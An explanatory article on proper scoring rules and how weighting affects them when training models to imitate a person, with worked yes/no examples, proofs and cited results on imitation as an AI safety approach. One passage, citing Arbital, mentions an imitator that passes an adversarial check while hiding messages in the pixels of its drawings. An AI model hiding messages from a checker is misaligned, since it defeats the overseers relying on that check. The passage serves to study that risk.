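# Proper scoring rules for training models to imitate people, and what weighting does to their incentives

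## What is a scoring rule, and how is it used to train an imitator?

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a score to a probability forecast based on what happened. A weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain gets one score if it rains and another if it doesn't, and the average over many days measures how good the forecasts were. The same formulas also work as training objectives in machine learning, where a computer gradually adjusts a model to improve its average score. One of them, the log score, is the standard objective for training large language models on text.

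A *predictor* is a model that takes a situation and assigns a probability to each thing a person might do in it. An *imitator* is a predictor that also picks an action at random according to those probabilities and performs it. If the probabilities are right, the imitator agrees, refuses, and makes each mistake as often as the person would.

AI safety researchers became interested in imitators because a system that does what a sensible person would do seems less dangerous than one that pursues a hand-written goal, which may be wrong. Whether scoring produces such a system depends on the formula, and the formula needs more care when designers want some outcomes or aspects of behaviour to count more than others.

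### A person who says yes 70% of the time

Suppose a person spends all day answering requests to extend a deadline. She answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and adds a sentence of explanation, which we will ignore for now. Nothing in a request indicates which answer she will choose.

A *probability distribution* is a list of the possible outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to 1. Hers is 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". The predictor sees only her individual answers, not these probabilities, and must state its own distribution before each answer.

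A *loss* is a number that measures how badly a forecast did, so lower is better. Some papers, including *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024), instead treat scores as rewards to maximise, which only flips the sign. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. Using natural logarithms, a predictor that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 gets a loss of 0.11 if the person says yes and 2.30 if she says no.

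The *expected value* of the loss is its average over the possible outcomes, each counted in proportion to how often it actually occurs. A prediction of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 2.30, or about 0.76. A prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 whatever she answers. The prediction of 0.9 therefore does worse on average, even though it correctly favors the more likely answer.

Another common scoring rule, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the stated probability of each possible outcome and 1 (for the outcome that happened) or 0 (for the others). Of the same two predictors, the one that states 0.9 gets 0.02 after a yes and 1.62 after a no, which averages to 0.50. The one that states 0.5 also gets 0.50. They tie because both are 0.2 away from the true probability, whereas under the log score the overconfident predictor does worse.

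### The training loop

*Training* means repeatedly adjusting a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. A large language model has billions of parameters or more. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes the usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent. The computer runs the model on a small random batch of examples and computes the loss. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. It moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with another batch.

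The yes/no case is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the predictor has a single parameter, a raw number that a fixed formula (the logistic function) converts into a probability *p* of "yes". With the log score, each "yes" from the person pushes the raw number up by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, and each "no" pushes it down by an amount proportional to *p*. At *p* = 0.5 the pushes are equal in size, but the upward ones come more often, so *p* climbs. On average the push is

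0.7 × (1 − *p*) − 0.3 × *p* = 0.7 − *p*,

which is zero exactly when *p* = 0.7. Above that, the rare but large downward pushes win. In practice *p* keeps jiggling around 0.7, since every batch is a random sample of her answers.

A real model uses the same parameters for a vast number of situations, and as Aboulalaâ notes, nothing guarantees that training reaches the lowest possible loss.

Nobody can list every explanation she might write, so the predictor works through the text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, as language models do. It gives a distribution over the first token, then a distribution over the second given the first, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of the actual tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Since the logarithm turns products into sums, the log score of the answer is the sum of the log scores of its tokens. If the predictor gave 0.7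 to "yes" and then a total probability of 0.1 to the explanation she wrote, the loss is 0.36 + 2.30 = 2.66, the same as scoring the full answer at 0.07. During training, the model always gets the person's real earlier words as context, never its own guesses at them. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this teacher forcing in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*.

This additivity is a large part of why the log score became the usual choice for text. The log score requires only the probability of what the person wrote, while the Brier score requires the probability of everything she might have written. Shao and colleagues point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. They therefore applied the Brier score to one token at a time, so that the only alternatives are the tokens in the vocabulary.

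### From stated probabilities to an answer

After training, the imitator answers requests without the person. If the predictor assigns a probability of 0.7 to yes and 0.3 to no, the imitator draws its answer at random with those probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, which is divided into one piece per outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability. The piece the dart hits is the answer. Over many such requests, the imitator answers yes about 70% of the time.

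A system that always picks the likeliest answer says yes to everybody. Its overall pattern of answers is then nothing like the person's, even though she could easily have given each answer on its own.

Chatbots usually operate somewhere between these two. Jurafsky and Martin describe temperature sampling, which sharpens the distribution before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, a stated 0.7 becomes about 0.84. They explain that a language model gives a little probability to each of many odd tokens, and that together these add up. Aboulalaâ puts the combined share at a few percent, and at 3% per token, a 500-token text is almost certain to contain at least one. Sharpening or trimming the distribution suppresses these errors, but it also means that a typical deployed system is not an imitator in the strict sense, which would draw from the distribution that the scoring rule graded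 without changing it.

### Why imitation looked like a safety method

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) made the clearest early request for a method of this kind in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They thought that writing a fully correct objective for a powerful AI system by hand was probably hopeless. Learning the objective from data has a related problem, because it is hard to be confident that the system has learned people's real goals and not similar ones that differ in some case nobody has checked.

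They suggested the target "do what a trusted human would have done", which they thought an AI could plausibly optimise both safely and usefully. Following an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, they added that a system which optimised this target correctly would do no worse than the trusted human would have done with the AI's capabilities.

The target still had to be stated precisely enough to train on. The agenda's goal is a measurable objective on which a system scores better the better it imitates. In the formal version, a system receives questions in ordinary language, has a large stock of earlier questions with one person's answers, and must produce answers like hers, ideally with some statistical guarantee. The agenda leaves open whether imitation could work for very hard tasks. Imitating an engineer who designs a new jet engine might require a detailed psychological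 model of the engineer, which could be harder to build than a system that designs the engine directly.

The agenda's first candidate for an objective was adversarial training, in which a second model classifies answers as the imitator's or the person's, and the imitator is rewarded when its answers are classified as the person's. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, compares this with having the imitator state a distribution over answers and scoring it by the log probability it assigned to the person's actual answer. Adversarial training can miss differences that the second model can't detect. For example, if a person draws cats, an imitator might draw cats with messages hidden in the pixels and still pass. According to Arbital, scoring against the person's real output removes this problem.

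The page also lists two drawbacks. The first is that some behaviour is easy to copy but hard to assign probabilities to. For instance, it is simple to imitate a person who multiplies two large secret primes and writes down the product, but recognising a given number as a likely output means factoring it. The second is that the score is hard to interpret in absolute terms. A predictor that states the correct probability, 0.7, in the yes/no example still has an expected log loss of 0.61, because the person is unpredictable. When the person's true distribution is unknown, the average loss alone doesn't show how much of it comes from her variability and how much from the predictor's mistakes.

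The safety of imitation learning is still under discussion. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction, and explain why they think each is flawed.

### How much of machine learning is already imitation

Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, considered imitation a dominant way of training models, although only a small minority of researchers said they worked on it. Image recognition systems copy the people who labelled the images, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. The main exceptions he named were game-playing systems and reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own actions. He worried that imitation might stop working as it was scaled up, and that developers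 would then replace it or add something to it.

Current language models fit his description for part of their training. Jurafsky and Martin divide training into three stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it does the same on a smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses. Both stages use cross-entropy loss, another name for the log score. The last stage, preference alignment, uses reinforcement learning or other reward-based methods to steer the model towards responses that people prefer, so Christiano's exception is now a routine step. After this stage, we have no particular reason to expect the model's probabilities to match anybody's behaviour.

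Some researchers use the log score to train models to imitate individual people. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 participants make 261,551 decisions across 12 psychological tasks, including gambles, learning games and divisions of money. They trained a language model to predict a participant's choices in one task from that person's record in the same task or a different one. On the learning games, given a record from the same task, the model's average log loss was 0.812, compared with 0.861 for Centaur, an earlier model trained on pooled experiments, and 0.916 for an off-the-shelf language model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 44%, 42% and 40% on what the participant did. The gain is modest, and it is hard to say how much room for improvement remains, for the reason just given about absolute scores.

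Asano and colleagues counted the loss only on the decisions in their transcripts, not on the instructions or feedback. The designer of the yes/no imitator could similarly score the "yes" or "no" and ignore the explanation, give the explanation a tenth of the weight, or penalise a wrongly predicted "no" five times as heavily. Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicat (2016), suggested in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* that scores should favour the aspects of behaviour people care about, since copying everything is wasteful.

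Even without weights, the choice of formula affects what the model learns. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the log score as the standard fine-tuning loss, but *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) also tests a recently popular substitute, minus the probability itself with no logarithm. In the yes/no example, a predictor that states *p* for "yes" then has an expected loss of −(0.3 + 0.4*p*), which is lowest at *p* = 1, so training pushes it towards stating that she always says yes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a similar contrast for tasks with right and wrong answers, where ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average probability of success and maximum likelihood maximises the average of its logarithm. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by the probability, so cases where the model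 rarely succeeds have much more influence on training.

Statisticians call a score *proper* if a predictor gets the lowest expected loss by stating the true probabilities, here those of what the person being imitated will do. For any score proposed for training an imitator, we need to know whether it is proper and, if so, whether it stays proper after the designer gives some parts of it more weight.

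## What makes a scoring rule proper?

To write the definition of a proper rule as a formula, let *p* stand for the true distribution, meaning how the person actually behaves, and *q* for the distribution the predictor states. If L(*q*, *p*) is the expected loss from stating *q* when outcomes follow *p*, a proper rule satisfies

L(*p*, *p*) ≤ L(*q*, *p*) for every *p* and every *q*.

It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *q* = *p*.

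The inequality has to hold for every *p* because nobody knows the person's probabilities in advance. A rule that always gave its lowest loss to a forecast of 0.7 would favor the correct forecast only for a person who says yes 70% of the time.

Training an imitator takes a strictly proper rule, because a rule that is only proper can give a wrong prediction the same expected loss as the right one. Suppose the loss is 0 when the outcome given the highest probability happens, and 1 otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, classify this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper. In the yes/no example, every stated probability of yes above 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.3. A predictor that states 0.99 therefore ties with one that states 0.7, although an imitator drawing from 0.99 would say no 1% of the time instead of 30%.

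The idea of a proper scoring rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that forecast verification had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because people couldn't agree on how to measure a forecast's quality. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, he was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952, and John McCarthy was the first to clearly state the modern definition of a proper scoring rule, in 1956.

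A real predictor sees many different requests and can state a different distribution for each. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the definition carries over: a rule is proper exactly when the average loss across all situations is lowest for a predictor that states, in each one, the true probabilities given what it can see. Suppose the person says yes to 90% of requests on Mondays and 50% on Fridays, with equally many requests on both days. A predictor that can't see the day does best by always stating a 70% chance of yes. An imitator that draws its answers from that forecast matches her overall rate, but says yes too rarely on Mondays and too often on Fridays.

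### The yes/no example under three rules

The *linear rule*, mentioned earlier as a substitute for the log score, rewards the predictor with the probability it gave to what happened. For two outcomes, the Brier score can be written more simply than the sum used earlier. If *q* is now the stated probability of yes, the loss is (1 − *q*)² after a yes and *q*² after a no. These losses are half the earlier ones, but multiplying every loss by the same positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change the best forecast. The log score is −ln *q* after a yes and −ln(1 − *q*) after a no.

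For the person who says yes 70% of the time, the expected losses are:

| Stated probability of yes | Linear | Brier (short form) | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | −0.580 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | −0.660 | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | −0.696 | 0.294 | 1.389 |
| 1 | −0.700 | 0.300 | infinite |

The expected linear loss keeps falling as the probability on "yes" rises to 1, because each extra point of probability lowers the loss by a point 70% of the time and raises it by a point only 30% of the time.

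The expected Brier loss is 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*². Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(*q* − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is lowest at *q* = 0.7. The 0.21 is the part that no predictor can avoid.

The expected log loss is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). Its slope is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.7. The minimum is 0.611 nats. Nats are the unit for log losses that use natural logarithms.

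A small change makes the linear rule strictly proper. The predictor now receives twice the probability it gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all its stated probabilities. The subtracted term penalizes concentrated forecasts. In the example, stating 1 now scores 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 on average, while stating 0.7 scores 1.16 − 0.58 = 0.58. This new reward is the Brier score with the sign flipped and a constant added. Dividing the original linear reward by the square root of the same sum of squares gives a third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, which averages 0.76 for stating 0.7 and 0.70 for stating 1.

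### Proofs for the log and Brier scores

With more than two outcomes, let *p*ᵢ be the true probability of outcome *i* and *q*ᵢ the forecast probability. The *excess loss* of a forecast is its expected loss minus the expected loss of forecasting the true distribution. A rule is strictly proper if every forecast other than the true distribution has positive excess loss.

For the log score, the excess loss is

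Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

where Σ means adding up over the outcomes that the person sometimes produces. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The proof that it is never negative, known as Gibbs' inequality, uses one fact about logarithms: ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, with equality only at *x* = 1. Taking *x* = *q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ gives

Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) ≥ −Σ *p*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ − 1) = 1 − Σ *q*ᵢ ≥ 0.

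The last step holds because probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The whole chain equals zero only if every ratio *q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ is 1, which means the forecast matches the true distribution on everything the person does. That leaves no probability for things she never does.

The Brier score can be handled one outcome at a time. Outcome *i* either happens, with probability *p*ᵢ, or doesn't. The expected squared gap between *q*ᵢ and the result is

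*p*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)² + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*q*ᵢ² = (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)² + *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

The predictor cannot affect the last term. Summed over outcomes, the excess loss is Σ(*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)², the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities, which is zero only when the lists are identical.

In the yes/no example, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 both have an excess loss of 0.04 under the short Brier score. Under the log score, the excess is 0.08 for the forecast of 0.5 and 0.15 for the forecast of 0.9.

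Only some measures of the difference between two distributions can be the excess loss of a proper scoring rule. A designer might prefer to minimise the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the two distributions' probabilities for any event, but Waghmare and Ziegel report that no proper scoring rule has this as its excess loss. The total variation distance belongs to a large family of standard measures, the φ-divergences, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the only member that comes from a proper rule.

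### The curve behind every proper rule

There is a general recipe for proper rules, and with two outcomes it can be drawn as a graph. The horizontal axis shows *p*, the true probability of yes, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the expected loss. For a fixed forecast, say 0.9, the expected loss is *p* times the loss after a yes plus (1 − *p*) times the loss after a no, which is a straight line in *p*. For the short Brier score, the line falls from 0.81 on the left edge, where she always says no, to 0.01 on the right edge, where she always says yes.

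If we draw one such line for every possible forecast, the bottom edge of the lines forms an arch with height *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. This height is the lowest expected loss any forecast can achieve for each kind of person, and statisticians call it the entropy of the rule.

Because the Brier score is proper, the line for a forecast of 0.9 touches the arch where the true probability is 0.9 and never passes below it, so the line is tangent to the arch at that point. At a true probability of 0.7, the line is at 0.25 and the arch is at 0.21. The gap of 0.04 is the excess loss from stating 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7.

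Every proper rule for yes/no outcomes has a picture like this, apart from some that produce infinite losses in awkward places. The argument runs in both directions. If a rule is proper, its arch is the lower edge of a set of straight lines, and such an edge can only bend downwards, which mathematicians call *concave*. Conversely, a tangent to a concave curve never dips below it. Someone who starts from any concave curve H and uses its tangents as the lines therefore gets a proper rule, since the lowest line at each true probability is the one that touches the curve there. Reading the heights of the tangent at the two edges gives the losses:

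loss after a yes = H(*q*) + (1 − *q*) × slope of H at *q*

loss after a no = H(*q*) − *q* × slope of H at *q*

If H(*q*) = *q*(1 − *q*), whose slope is 1 − 2*q*, the scores for the two outcomes are (1 − *q*)² and *q*², which together make up the Brier score. If H is the Shannon entropy, −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), the result is the log score.

The rule is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. The zero-one score has a tent instead of an arch, and all forecasts above 0.5 share the line along the tent's right side, so they tie. The linear rule is not proper at all, because an honest forecast can have a higher expected loss than an exaggerated one. When the true probability is 0.7, the line for a forecast of 0.7 is at −0.58, while the line for a forecast of 1 is lower, at −0.70.

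With three or more outcomes, the lines become planes and the arch becomes a dome, but the result is the same. McCarthy stated it for a finite number of outcomes in 1956, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971 as part of a theory of subjective probability. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised McCarthy's version using convex analysis, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a simpler and more general theorem that also covers continuous outcomes. They treat scores as rewards, which flips the picture into a convex bowl with tangents underneath, but the gap between curve and tangent stays the same.

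By the theorem, someone designing an imitator can choose from infinitely many proper rules. The same forecast is best under all of them, and the shape of the curve determines how heavily a rule penalizes each kind of mistake.

### Probabilities near zero

The choice of curve matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose the person forwards 1% of requests to her manager, and a predictor puts the probability at 0.01%. The excess loss is 0.0099², or about 0.0001, under the short Brier score and about 0.036 under the log score.

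The two scales are not directly comparable, so it helps to compare this error with one of the same size at a higher probability, under each score. If the true probability is 50% and the predictor states 49.01%, the Brier excess is again about 0.0001, but the log excess is only about 0.0002. The log score therefore penalises the error about the rare behaviour more than 180 times as much as the error about the common one, while the Brier score penalises both equally.

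If the predictor assigns zero probability to forwarding, its Brier excess is still only 0.0001, but its log loss is infinite the first time she does it. Training on the log score therefore creates a strong incentive to keep some probability on anything the person might conceivably do.

The log score also penalizes understating a rare behaviour more than overstating it. If the numbers are swapped, so that she forwards 0.01% of requests and the predictor states 1%, the log excess falls to about 0.0095, roughly a quarter of what it was, while the Brier excess is unchanged. This is a problem for an imitator because it acts on its forecast. An imitator that overstates the rate this way forwards requests a hundred times as often as she does, for a small increase in loss.

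A theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery include in their review, explains the difference between the two rules. Suppose someone acts as if the answer will be yes whenever the forecast probability exceeds a threshold *c*. Acting when the answer is no incurs a loss of *c*, and failing to act when the answer is yes incurs a loss of 1 − *c*. Under mild conditions, every proper rule for yes/no outcomes adds up these losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with some amount of emphasis on each.

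The Brier score puts equal emphasis on every threshold. The log score's emphasis at threshold *c* is 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. Forecasting 0.01% instead of 1% leads to a wrong decision only when the threshold lies between those two numbers, which is a narrow range but one that the log score emphasizes heavily. Someone who knows which decisions will depend on the imitator's probabilities could in principle choose a rule to suit those decisions.

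### Locality

A scoring rule is *local* if, like the log score, it depends only on the probability assigned to what happened. In 1979 José Bernardo proved that, under regularity conditions, every proper local rule is a multiple of the log score plus a term that depends only on the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel give a short proof for continuous outcomes using the curve, and the proof for a finite number of outcomes needs only calculus.

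Suppose the loss is s(*q*ᵢ) when outcome *i* happens, for some smooth function s with slope s′. The predictor's expected loss is Σ *p*ᵢ s(*q*ᵢ), and its stated probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't reduce the expected loss, so *p*ᵢ × s′(*q*ᵢ) must be the same for every outcome. If the rule is proper, stating the true probabilities minimizes the expected loss, so *p*ᵢ × s′(*p*ᵢ) is the same for every outcome.

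With three or more outcomes, one probability can change while another stays fixed, because the remaining ones can adjust to keep the total at 1. So *x* × s′(*x*) must be the same number for all *x*. The slope s′(*x*) is then that number divided by *x*, so s(*x*) must be a multiple of the logarithm of *x* plus a constant.

The argument fails when there are only two outcomes, because the probability of no is always 1 minus the probability of yes, so neither can change alone. This is why the short Brier score can use just one probability in the yes/no example.

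The theorem implies that the linear rule cannot be proper for a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, because the rule is local and isn't logarithmic. The same is true of any other smooth, non-logarithmic function of the next token's probability. For whole answers, any strictly proper rule other than the logarithmic one has to take into account the probabilities of answers that the person didn't write. That difficulty led Shao and colleagues to score one token at a time.

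It is less clear whether locality is a virtue in itself. Gneiting and Raftery quote Bernardo's view that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they put near the true value. They call this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite. A forecaster who expected 19 degrees on a day that reached 20 did better than one who expected 5, but a local rule cannot take this into account.

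### Scoring forecasts of numbers

Some behaviour is a number, such as how many days the person gives when she agrees to extend a deadline. The log score can handle such numbers by using a density, which is probability per unit of length, but densities have no upper limit, and this causes problems. Gneiting and Raftery describe one that emerged in a 2005 forecasting competition, the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge. If the results can only take certain exact values, a forecaster can improve the log score by placing artificially tall spikes of density on those values.

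The usual alternative is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. For every number *x*, a forecast of the number of days implies a probability F(*x*) that the answer to "Will it be at most *x* days?" is yes. The CRPS adds up the short Brier scores for these questions across all thresholds *x*. The loss is the area under the curve that equals F(*x*)² below the observed number and (F(*x*) − 1)² at or above it. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite average, and its excess loss is the area under the squared difference between the stated and true versions of F.

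Suppose she gives three days. If a predictor puts all its probability on a single number of days, its CRPS is the size of its error in days, so it scores 1 for four days and 7 for ten. A predictor that gives equal chances to two days and four days has a CRPS of 0.5. Under the log score, with whole days as the outcomes, its loss would be infinite because it gave no probability to three days.

An equivalent formula that is easier to compute is the average distance between a random draw from the forecast and the observed number, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. In the last case this gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This version needs only samples, so it can score a model that can produce behaviour but can't state probabilities. Arbital's complaint that some behaviour is easy to copy and hard to assign probabilities to is therefore less of a problem here, although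 the method requires a sensible distance between outcomes. Days have such a distance, and Gneiting and Raftery extend the CRPS to lists of numbers with the *energy score*, which uses the same formula with ordinary geometric distance. It is much less obvious what the distance between written explanations should be.

A natural way to grade an imitator is to let it act and measure how far its action is from the person's, but without the subtraction this score is improper. Gneiting and Raftery show that if the loss is the average squared distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome, the best forecast puts all its probability on the mean. If she gives one day half the time and seven days half the time, an honest imitator has an expected squared distance of 18, while one that always gives four days, which she never does, has 9. Under the CRPS, the honest imitator has an expected loss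 of 1.5 and the one that always gives four days has 3.

### Does the forecaster minimise expected loss?

These results all assume that the forecaster tries to minimise expected loss. Economists also use scoring rules to pay people for stating their beliefs, and there the assumption often fails. Savage conceded that paying people this way may require their utility to be linear in money, but he thought this tolerable for moderate sums (quoted in Carvalho, 2015, *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*).

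Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a yes is 70%, but dislikes large losses so much that she minimises the expected square of her log loss. Her best report is about 0.59, because moving towards 50% reduces her loss if the answer is no. Carvalho cites 1970 work by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, who found the same pattern under the Brier score for certain preferences. Cautious people report distributions that are too even, and people who enjoy risk report ones that are too sharp. An experimenter who knows how a person values money can adjust the payments to compensate.

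This correction is not enough for people who also distort probabilities. Psychologists have found that when people choose between gambles, they tend to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. Carvalho proves that such people report the distorted probabilities even when the scoring rule fully accounts for their attitude to money. Using a standard formula with values that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted to experimental data, he calculates that someone with a belief of 80% would report 60.7% if all the possible scores are gains and 74.3% if they are all losses. Adding a constant to every score, which makes no difference to someone who minimises expected loss, can therefore change the report. A competing theory of how people choose predicts a report of 56.9% for the same belief when the scores are gains. Carvalho did not test these predictions on forecasters,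 but he does show that an experimenter who can measure a person's distortion can work out their true belief from their report.

Gradient descent lowers the average loss and has no comparable attitude to risk, so the assumption is much more reasonable for a trained predictor than for a paid human. But it applies only to the quantity that the computer averages. Meteorologists, for instance, often convert scores into *skill scores*, which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. The reference forecast's score depends on the outcomes, so the formula's denominator does too. For skill scores based on the Brier score, Murphy found that the advantage of misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows.

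The definition uses expected loss, but training minimises the average loss over a finite record of the person's behaviour. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that if some setting of the model's parameters gives the true distribution in every situation, minimising the average of any strictly proper score finds that setting as the amount of data grows without limit. They add that forecasting models usually can't represent the true distribution exactly, and that different strictly proper rules then generally lead to different forecasts.

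## Does training on a proper score yield the person's behaviour?

A strictly proper score has its lowest expected loss at the person's true probabilities, but whether a trained network states them depends on more than the score. The network has to be able to represent those probabilities, training has to get close to the right parameters, and the record of her behaviour has to be large enough that accidental patterns in it don't matter much. Later requests also have to resemble the recorded ones. If everybody in the record asked for an extension of less than two weeks, the loss never depended on what the network would state for a six-month extension, so training could leave it with almost any answer.

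Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, work out how much data is enough in an idealised case. They study *behaviour cloning*, which means training a model to predict an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Suppose the computer has a list of *N* candidate predictors, one of which is exactly right, and picks the one with the lowest log loss on *n* demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the chosen predictor's distribution and the expert's is at most

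2 ln(*N*/δ)/*n*.

This is the squared Hellinger distance, which adds up, over all outcomes, the squared difference between the square roots of the outcome's probabilities under the two distributions. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, the bound is 0.0037. For a single yes/no answer, that is roughly the distance between a stated probability of 0.75 and a true probability of 0.7. A trillion candidates would raise the bound only to 0.0064, so a very flexible model can still learn from a reasonable amount of data.

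The guarantee assumes that one candidate is exactly right. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by using neural networks as the experts and giving each imitator the same architecture as its expert, which nobody can do when the expert is a person.

### Ignorance and variability

A proper score elicits the predictor's *credence*, the probability it assigns to each outcome given everything it has learned. That probability reflects both how much the person's answers vary and how little the predictor has learned about her. A predictor that gives a 0.7 probability of yes may have learned that she says yes 70% of the time, or it may just lack information about her.

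Suppose a new colleague always says yes. A predictor starts by treating every rate of yes from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and updates correctly. After seeing *k* yeses in a row, it assigns a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) to the next answer being yes. After three answers, that probability is 0.8. No other forecast has a lower expected loss given what the predictor knows, but an imitator that samples from this one refuses one request in five, even though the colleague never refuses. After 98 answers, the forecast is 0.99. More data reduces the uncertainty that comes from ignorance about a person, but not the uncertainty that comes from the person's own variability.

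Whether the imitator behaves like a person also depends on whether it sees its earlier answers. Suppose 70% of an office's staff always say yes and 30% always say no, and a predictor isn't told whose answers it is predicting. It should give yes a probability of 0.7 on the first request. If the imitator answers every request without seeing its earlier answers, it produces a mixture of yeses and noes that no one in the office would give. If it does see them, it gives yes a probability of 1 after a first yes, and 0 after a first no. Each run then matches one consistent member of staff, and many runs produce the two types in the right proportions.

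### Why accuracy favours the wrong imitator

The system that always gives the most likely answer, which is yes, agrees with the person more often than an imitator that draws its answers from a correct forecast. On the same requests, the first matches her answer 70% of the time. The imitator matches it when she and the imitator both say yes or both say no, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

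A designer who measures accuracy, the share of answers that match, will therefore prefer the system whose overall behaviour is less like the person's. Many studies of simulated people report accuracy, and a higher figure may not mean better imitation.

### From tokens to whole answers

The log score adds up over the tokens of a written answer because of the chain rule of probability. If the answer consists of tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, the definition of conditional probability gives

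*q*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) = *q*(*x*₁) × *q*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *q*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the sum of the per-token losses, so a network that minimises them is minimising a strictly proper score for the whole answer.

The excess loss splits up in the same way. The Kullback-Leibler divergence for whole answers is the sum, over positions in the text, of the average divergence for the next token. The average is over the beginnings the person writes, so an error after a beginning she never writes adds nothing. Suppose the predictor is right about how often she says yes and how she explains a yes, but its forecasts of her explanations after a "no" have an excess loss of 1. Since she says no 30% of the time, this adds 0.3 to the total.

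Shao and colleagues show that the sum of per-token Brier scores is strictly proper, although it differs from the Brier score of the whole answer. This holds because each token's expected loss is lowest at the true conditional probabilities, and their product is the true probability of the text.

### The same optimum, different models

Shao and colleagues used this result to train translation and summarisation models with three strictly proper scores. Models trained from scratch learned fastest and had the best final results with the log score, followed by the spherical score and then the Brier score. The tests used two translation datasets, of 4.5 million and 35.8 million sentence pairs, and a set of 311,000 news articles with summaries. The researchers suggest that the log score's larger gradients help early in training. They also kept settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the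 log score, which may have disadvantaged the other two.

The Brier and spherical scores did better than the log score instead when the researchers trained models on the log score first and switched late in training, without increasing the total number of steps. On English-to-German translation, BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with Brier and 28.07 with spherical. The gains were larger for LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on 52,000 example instructions and responses. Its average BLEU across four translation tasks was 17.6 with the log score and 20.9 with the Brier score. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the averages were 20.7 and 22.4.

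In the first of these experiments, the Brier score and BLEU improved, but the log score got much worse. The Brier and log scores share an optimum, but a network that hasn't reached it can improve on one while getting worse on the other. The results are weak evidence of which score produces a better imitator, because Shao and colleagues generated translations with beam search, which looks for high-probability text, and BLEU doesn't measure whether a model's outputs vary as much as people's do.

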